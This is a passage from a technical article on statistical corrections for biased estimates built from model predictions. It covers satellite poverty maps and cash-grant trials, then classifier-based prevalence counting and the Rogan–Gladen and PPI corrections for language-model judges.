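| PPI, 10% labelled | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The uncorrected predictions were already nearly right. Linear calibration made them much worse because it divided by a k of about 0.79, when the k for these comparisons was 0.96, or 1.22 times as large. This result contradicts the paper's conclusion that both corrections bring the estimates into line with the surveys.

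This is probably because regions with aid projects differ from other regions in ways that show up in satellite images, such as having more towns. As with the red and blue stars, averages can be correct for groups that the features define, even when predictions for single villages shrink. A map's makers therefore can't publish one k for every use.

The Tweedie correction did better partly because it changed so little. It moved the 29 estimates by about a third of a point on average, and brought 20 of them closer to the surveyed difference. For Gaussian predictions with an R² of 0.75, the formula should have enlarged every difference by a third. It didn't, partly because the team estimated σ² from the training villages, where an overfitted network's errors are too small. When they used errors on held-out villages, as the theory requires, the correction overshot. The slope of 1.00 therefore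 depends on estimating σ² from training errors, which might not work as well in other comparisons.

The Tweedie correction did better in a further test, in which the team shuffled 30% of the labels used for training and calibration. Shuffling pulls every prediction towards the overall mean. Without correction, the slope fell to 0.64 and the error rose to 3.91 points. The correction brought the slope to 1.05 and the error down to 1.32 points. It can therefore remove shrinkage that affects all comparisons alike. With only 5% of labels shuffled, it gave no improvement (0.69 against 0.67).

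Some of the 29 differences exceed 20 points on a 100-point index, far more than an aid project could plausibly add. The differences mostly reflect where the funders chose to work. The experiment therefore tests whether a map can measure existing differences between places, and gives little evidence about whether it can measure a change that a programme causes.

### A cash grant that the satellite can't see

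Reich (2026), in *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis*, argues that a model may capture one fraction of the lasting differences between people or places, another fraction of their ordinary changes over time, and a third fraction, η_T, of the effect of a treatment. The estimated effect is η_T times the true one. But the k from a single survey is an average of the first two fractions, weighted by how much each kind of variation contributes to the variance of the outcome.

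In an agricultural trial that Reich uses as a guide, lasting differences accounted for 92% of the variance. Suppose a model captures 85% of those differences but only 10% of any change, whether or not a programme caused it. Then

k = 0.92 × 0.85 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.79,

the same as for the African wealth map. A true gain of 5 points appears as 0.5, and dividing by k raises it only to 0.63. A map-maker would see a good R² and a mild amount of shrinkage, while users would miss seven-eighths of the effect even after the correction.

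Suppose a model judges a household's wealth from an image of its neighbourhood, and the household spends a cash grant on food, school fees and a bicycle. Its wealth rises from 40 to 45, but the image doesn't change, so neither does the prediction. The model therefore captures none of the grant's effect, rather than 0.79 of it. The error also depends on treatment, since a household that reached 45 through the grant gets a lower prediction than one that was at 45 all along. Dividing the estimated effect by k doesn't recover the true effect, because the estimate is zero. The Tweedie correction fails too, because the treated and untreated groups have the same distribution of predictions and so receive the same adjustments.

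Reich suggests measuring how well the model tracks changes in untreated units by regressing the change in predictions on the change in true outcomes. If the slope is near zero, the model will probably miss treatment effects too. Dividing the estimated effect by this slope would correct it only if the model captured the same fraction of treatment effects as of ordinary changes. Reich conjectures that the two fractions are often similar but has tested this only on synthetic data. The check also requires labels for the same units at two dates. The Demographic and Health Surveys don't return to the same villages, so users of the African wealth maps can't apply the check with those surveys.

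### Cash grants in Togo and Kenya

Predictions missed a real effect in a randomised trial in Togo, although they were based on mobile-phone records instead of satellite images. During the COVID-19 pandemic, poor rural people received five monthly payments of about $13 to $15.50. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) compared people who were paid early with people who had not yet been paid. When outcomes were measured by telephone survey, the payments raised food security by 0.06 standard deviations and people's view of their own economic status by 0.04. When the same outcomes were predicted by a model trained on an earlier survey and phone records, the estimated effects were −0.003 and −0.013.

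The model predicted these outcomes poorly, with an R² below 0.05. Aiken and colleagues attribute this largely to the difficulty of predicting short-term changes among people who were all similarly poor. Linear calibration would be useless with such weak predictions. When the team trained a model on the later survey, it estimated a gain in mental health of 0.028 standard deviations, against 0.07 in the survey itself. In that data, R² was at most 0.026 for every outcome except a general poverty score. For a calibrated model k equals R², so dividing the estimated gain by k would raise it to more than one standard deviation and multiply its standard error by the same factor, which is at least 38.

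Treatment also changed the features. Of 824 measures of phone use, 180 differed significantly between the two groups, when chance alone would produce about 41. The model trained before the payments gave a significant negative effect on the poverty score, while the survey showed no significant effect. If the payments didn't make people poorer, the model's error must have depended on treatment, and no positive value of k can correct the estimate.

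Predictions can work when a programme changes something in the model's input data. Aiken and colleagues cite a study that used satellite images of housing quality to evaluate one-off grants of $1,000 in rural Kenya. Its estimates were similar to survey estimates but noisier. A $1,000 grant can pay for a new roof, which a household receiving $15 a month probably couldn't afford.

### When labels from elsewhere are enough

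Economists who work with satellite data have since made these conditions more precise. Rambachan and colleagues, whose proof of shrinkage in trials covered yes-or-no outcomes, also show how to recover the true effect with no outcome labels from the trial. In the simplest case, the estimate is

(mean prediction, treated − mean prediction, untreated) / (mean prediction, outcome present − mean prediction, outcome absent).

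The numerator comes from the trial and the denominator from labelled places elsewhere. Suppose a model gives burned fields an average burning score of 0.7 and unburned fields 0.3, a difference of 0.4. If payments to farmers lower the average score by 0.04, they lower the share of burned fields by 0.04/0.4, or 10 percentage points. For a yes-or-no outcome, the denominator is the slope of predictions on true values, so dividing by it is the same as dividing by k.

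This is valid if places with the same outcome produce the same distribution of images in the trial and in the labelled data, and if the treatment affects the images only through the outcome. The outcome can be more common in one data set than in the other. PPI does not allow for this difference if its correction sample comes from outside the trial, because the average error changes with the frequency of the outcome. For outcomes with several levels, Rambachan and colleagues use the images to estimate how treatment changes the share of places at each level, which avoids assuming a single straight line.

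They also show that averaging over different kinds of place can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Suppose half the villages gain 10 points and have a k of 0.2, while the other half lose 4 points and have a k of 0.8. The true average effect is +3, but the predicted effects are +2 and −3.2, which average −0.6. A single k for the whole map can't correct this, so each kind of village needs its own correction.

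They tested their method on a real trial of biometric payment cards for welfare programmes in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Officials had recorded poverty throughout the study area, so the team could compare its estimates with a benchmark, the effect on actual outcomes in all 291 sub-districts. The method used outcomes from only 136 of these, all untreated, plus villages outside the study. For three measures of poverty, its estimates had the same sign as the benchmark and a similar size. When the team compared images of treated and untreated villages with the same poverty status, it found no significant difference for two measures and a marginal one for the third, consumption. In this trial, the images seem to have reflected the programme's effect fairly well.

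Without outcomes from the trial, an analyst can run a partial check. If both conditions hold, different summaries of the images, such as night-time lights and roofing materials, should give the same estimated effect. Disagreement is evidence that a condition has failed. But the check can't detect the failure in the case of the cash grant that leaves no visible trace, because every summary would then give an effect of zero. Rambachan and colleagues also show how analysts can assume a limit on how much treatment directly changes the images, then report the range of effects consistent with that limit. The analyst has to justify the limit from knowledge of the programme, such as what people are likely to buy.

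Other recent methods don't require one map that suits every trial. *Adversarial Debiasing for Parameter Recovery* retrains the prediction model so that its predictions can be used for unbiased estimates in a later regression, and tests this on forest cover in Africa. Cadei, Demirel and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Causal Inferences*, train a model on labelled data from a similar experiment and apply it to a trial with no labels. For cash grants, such an experiment could show whether images change when households receive money, which labels from untreated villages can't show.

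## Counting with classifiers and language-model judges

Dividing by k corrects a difference between two groups, such as treated and untreated villages. Many studies instead estimate a level, like the share of posts that break a rule, of patients who stopped taking a drug, or of a chatbot's answers that are correct. They usually run a classifier on every item and count the positive labels. Even when the distributions match and the classifier is right 95% of the time, the count can be more than three times the true figure.

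### How an accurate classifier miscounts

Let θ be the true share of positives. A classifier's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of true positives that it labels positive. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of true negatives that it labels negative. It therefore gives positive labels to a fraction q₁ of the true positives and, wrongly, to a fraction 1 − q₀ of the true negatives. The expected share of positive labels is

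p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Suppose 2% of 10,000 posts break a rule, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 180 of the 200 bad posts and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones, for a total of 670, or 6.7%. With ten million posts, the flagged share would settle even closer to 6.7%. The formula has no term for a training set, and q₁ and q₀ can be the exact rates for these posts. A held-out test would correctly measure an accuracy of about 95%.

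The count is right only if the false positives happen to equal the missed positives, which requires

θ = (1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁).

*Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) gives this formula and notes that the count is biased at every other value of θ. For the classifier above, the count is unbiased only when θ is one-third.

Researchers in quantification, the field that studies such counts, often blame distribution shift for errors. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), which introduces a competition in the field, warns that counting labels becomes less accurate as the new data differ more from the training data. This emphasis on shift is well founded, because with matched data an analyst can raise the classifier's cut-off until false positives and missed positives balance on a validation set, and the count for the whole population will then be right.

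The balance doesn't hold within groups, though. Suppose the adjusted classifier catches half of the bad posts and wrongly flags 1.02% of the harmless ones, which gives the correct 2% overall. If its error rates are the same everywhere, it reports 5.9% for a section of the site where the true rate is 10%, and 1.1% for a section where it is 0.2%. Rewriting the formula shows why:

p = (1 − q₀) + Jθ, with J = q₁ + q₀ − 1.

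This J, known as Youden's J, is the shrinkage factor for a yes-or-no label. Here it is 0.49, so the counts show about half of any true difference between sections.

Common accuracy scores can hide an imbalance between false positives and false negatives. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) measured how often language models recommend products that aren't in a shop's catalogue. Ravikumar compared six automatic ways of deciding whether a title was in the catalogue with 201 human judgments. On the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, a language model scored 0.90 and a widely used text-matching rule 0.86. Yet on a catalogue of toys, the language model underestimated the share of titles in the catalogue by 1 percentage point, while the matching rule overestimated it by 28. Across all the catalogues, the language model made 16 mistakes in one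 direction and 8 in the other, leaving a net error of 4 percentage points.

### Averaging probabilities instead of counting labels

Most classifiers compute a probability and compare it with a cut-off to assign a label. If the probabilities are calibrated, each object given a probability of 0.3 should add 0.3 to the count. Averaging the probabilities does this, and the average has expected value θ. Thresholding replaces each 0.3 with 0 and each 0.8 with 1, and these changes don't necessarily cancel.

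*SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that estimates how many records meet a condition written in ordinary language. In its example, a hospital wants to know how many of 50,000 patients stopped a diabetes drug because it wasn't working. In a random sample of 1,000, 50 patients each have a 0.8 probability of meeting the condition, and the rest have a probability of effectively zero. The average probability is 0.04, which gives an estimate of 2,000 patients. Counting everyone above 0.5 would give 2,500, and counting everyone above 0.9 would give none.

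*Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift* (2020) cites work from 2010 in which averaging probabilities worked better than counting labels when there was no shift. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that averaging can also work under covariate shift, because the probability of a positive label for given features stays the same.

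Thresholding also distorts regressions. Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, considers comparing an outcome between members and non-members of a group when only a small labelled sample records membership. The labelled and unlabelled data come from one distribution. Using the calibrated probability as the explanatory variable is the safe Berkson case, but replacing it with a hard label multiplies the estimated difference by κ. If the regression has no other variables, κ is the share of true members among objects labelled as members minus the share among those labelled as non-members.

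For the 10,000 posts, κ is 180/670 − 20/9,330, or about 0.27. If rule-breaking posts really get 100 more views than harmless ones, flagged posts get only 27 more than unflagged ones. An analyst with calibrated probabilities can calculate κ before looking at any outcomes, and so predict how much a cut-off will shrink the estimated difference.

When the regression includes control variables, Kurbucz requires the probabilities to be calibrated among objects that share the same values of those variables. Calibration over the whole population isn't enough, just as it wasn't for the stellar ages. To check the condition, Kurbucz proposes regressing the true labels on the probabilities and the control variables in the labelled sample. If the control variables still help to predict the label, the condition has failed.

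SignalCount shows how large this failure can be. Its target is the verdict of a slower language model, so its errors are measured against that model, not human judgment. Over 1.66 million records, the system's original calibration gave probabilities that added up to 1.01 times the number of positive verdicts. But the estimated counts totalled 2.26 times the number of positive verdicts for conditions that fewer than 1% of records met, and 0.90 times the number for conditions that more than 20% met. Each condition is a group with its own rate, and the estimates shrank towards the rate for all conditions pooled.

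In a smaller set of tests, averaging had a median error of about 30%, while counting records above a cut-off of 0.35 had a median error of 22%. Counting was much less accurate with other cut-offs, with a median error of 158% at 0.1 and 88% at 0.9. Counting with a well-chosen cut-off can therefore be more accurate than averaging imperfectly calibrated probabilities, but Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues needed past verdicts to find that cut-off.

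### Dividing out the error rates

An analyst who has only hard labels can solve the counting formula for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / J.

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the posts, it gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85 = 0.02, the true rate. The analyst estimates q₁ and q₀ from a correction sample.

Dividing by J also magnifies errors in the inputs. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, J is 0.2, and a 2-point error in the count becomes a 10-point error in the corrected rate. At J = 0 the labels are unrelated to the truth, so p equals 1 − q₀ whatever θ is, and no correction is possible. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

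[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J².

Here n is the number of objects counted, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of true negatives and true positives in the correction sample. Counting more objects reduces only the first term.

When positives are rare, most of the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from estimating the specificity. With 200 labelled harmless posts, the corrected rate in the example has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the true rate of 2%. The correction can therefore be too imprecise to be useful even when the classifier is good, as it is here with J = 0.85.

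*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of posts. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the model's sensitivity is 90%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises the measured rate to 0.19%, and about half of the detections are false. The team normally reports the uncorrected rate and applies the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. It estimates the error rates from a random part of the same daily sample, which avoids a mismatch between the posts used to estimate the errors and the posts being measured.

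The correction can also produce impossible estimates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the corrected rate is negative whenever the model labels fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. The study sets these negative rates to zero. Because the false-positive estimate is based on only three errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%.

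In Ravikumar's audit of recommendations, the uncorrected share of film titles missing from the catalogue was 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7% for the four models, and the correction pushed three of these rates below zero. Ravikumar attributes this to having only three labelled titles that were actually missing. The published figures suggest that the 40 labelled titles in the catalogue mattered more. The automatic judge wrongly called one of them missing, its only mistake on the 43 labelled titles. This implies a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, which is higher than three of the four uncorrected rates.

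*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that finds about a fifth of the defects in automated customer transactions. The paper estimates that a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%, but describes this as only an order-of-magnitude estimate. On one test set that contained defects, the model reported none, so no formula based on its count could have recovered the true rate.

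### Language models as judges

AI developers now often use one language model to grade another's answers, because people can't read them all. The usual score is the share of answers the judge marks correct, which comes from counting positive labels. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Its errors cancel for a model that is right 75% of the time. But a model with a true accuracy of 50% scores 60%, and one with 90% scores 84%, so a 40-point gap appears as 24 points.

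They simulated this judge with 1,000 answers to grade and a correction sample of 200. The 95% confidence intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy unless the true accuracy was close to 75%. Intervals from the Rogan–Gladen correction contained it about 95% of the time.

They found the same bias in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the raw win rates of all six models tested were biased against the human votes. The correction, based on a random 10% of the votes, reduced the bias for all six. Because the split was random, a mismatch between the correction sample and the other answers can't explain the raw bias. The judge was trained on other data, so distribution shift may help explain its mistakes, but given those mistakes, the miscount follows from the formula.

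Human labels collected to correct a judge could instead be used alone to estimate accuracy. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge's corrected score is more precise than that estimate, assuming that the judge can grade unlimited answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%, even in the most favourable case, where true accuracy is 50%. None of seven judges was good enough on Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

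Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with the same labels, even basic PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that Rogan–Gladen is the PPI++ formula with weight w = 1/J, whereas basic PPI has w = 1. When J = 0.2 and the true accuracy is 50%, Rogan–Gladen multiplies any chance difference between the judge's scores on the new answers and on the correction sample by 5, while PPI++ multiplies it by about 0.2 and relies mostly on the human labels. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, Rogan–Gladen intervals for judges with J = 0.2 were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

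Chen and colleagues also used human votes on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. J was between 0.14 and 0.46. They treated a random 10% of the votes as the correction sample, and repeated this 1,000 times. The 90% intervals had the following average widths, where 1 would cover every possible win rate:

| Method | Average width of interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |
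| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |

Intervals around the raw score were narrow, but for some pairs of models they never contained the true win rate. The comparison doesn't include intervals computed from the human labels alone. With 41 to 49 votes, the standard formula gives those a width of about 0.23 to 0.26, so these judges seem to have saved no human work.

### Reusing a correction on another model

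Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen despite its wider intervals because it can stay accurate under label shift, a change in the share of correct answers that biases PPI. Suppose the judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% grades a model that is right 50% of the time, but the correction sample comes from an easier or harder set of questions. If 25% of the answers in that sample are correct, PPI estimates the model's accuracy at 40%, and if 75% are correct, it estimates 60%. Rogan–Gladen estimates 50% both times because it uses only the judge's error rates from the sample. The estimate stays accurate only if those error rates are the same in the sample and the test set.

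One way to save labels is to measure the judge's error rates on one model's answers and use them to correct the scores of other models. The corrected gap between two models is the raw gap divided by J. Fiedler tested this in simulations where the true gap was 5 points and J was 0.3 for model A's answers. When J was 0.6 for model B's answers, the shared correction had a larger bias than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true gap less often.

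For example, suppose A is right 70% of the time and B 75%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 65% on A's answers and both 80% on B's. The raw scores are then 56% and 65%, a gap of 9 points instead of 5. Dividing that gap by A's J of 0.3 gives 30 points.

Fiedler found a more serious case in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, were given the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B without the final answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen in biology, according to the answer key. The gaps below are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

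| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| J on Qwen's answers | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| True gap | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw gap | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen's answers | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The gap in raw scores already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction made it 2.6 times as large with Mistral Large as judge and 1.9 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. The corrected 95% intervals excluded zero for both judges, so a reader would have confidently concluded that Qwen was better. With error rates measured separately for each model, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the sign right but overstated the gap. Fiedler used a single random split of the questions, so an unlucky correction sample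 may explain the overestimate.

The raw sign error resembles the effect of interstellar dust on stellar ages, where something other than the label changed the readings in one group. Mistral Large recognised 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Some of these apparent mistakes may reflect the instructions, which asked whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, because a model can give poor reasons and still choose the right answer.

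Fiedler also derives how far a borrowed correction moves a model's estimated accuracy. If q₀, q₁ are the judge's error rates for this model and q₀′, q₁′, J′ are the values borrowed from another, the bias is

[θ(q₁ − q₁′) − (1 − θ)(q₀ − q₀′)] / J′.

For Gemma 3 in biology, with Mistral Large as judge, this is about −46 points. The corrected accuracy was 24%, while the true accuracy was 77%. The raw miscount can occur without a shift, but this further error comes from a shift between the answers used to measure the judge and the answers it then grades.

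Checking that J is similar for both models helps, but may not be enough. In mathematics the two models were almost equally accurate, and the differences in J were within sampling error for both judges. With the shared correction, Gemma 3 was still estimated to be behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals again excluded zero. With PPI++, it was estimated to be behind by less than 1 point, and the intervals included the true gap of +0.3.

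The safer design is to label answers from both models. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) does this for machine translation. People score two systems' translations of the same texts, and the paper applies PPI to the differences between the scores. The estimated gap between the systems is unbiased even if the automatic metric favours one of them. The share of human labels saved is again roughly R², but here it is the R² between human and automatic score differences. A metric can therefore rate single translations well and still save few labels when the systems are similar.

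Companies that need thousands of estimates a day can't collect new labels for each one. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes a system that measures the share of positives in each range of classifier scores once, then applies these shares to hundreds of experiments. The system would not detect when an experiment changed how often items with a given score are positive.

SignalCount also reuses one calibration for new customers and conditions. Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues tried to adjust it to each condition with the expectation-maximisation method that worked for the J-PLUS star catalogue, but the median error rose from 29% to 67%. They suspect that the method's assumption of pure label shift fails when the meaning of a positive changes between conditions. So they kept the original estimates and widened the intervals according to how wrong past estimates had been. For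 customers left out of the fitting, the 90% intervals contained the slower model's count 92% of the time, but their median width was 1.59 times the count.
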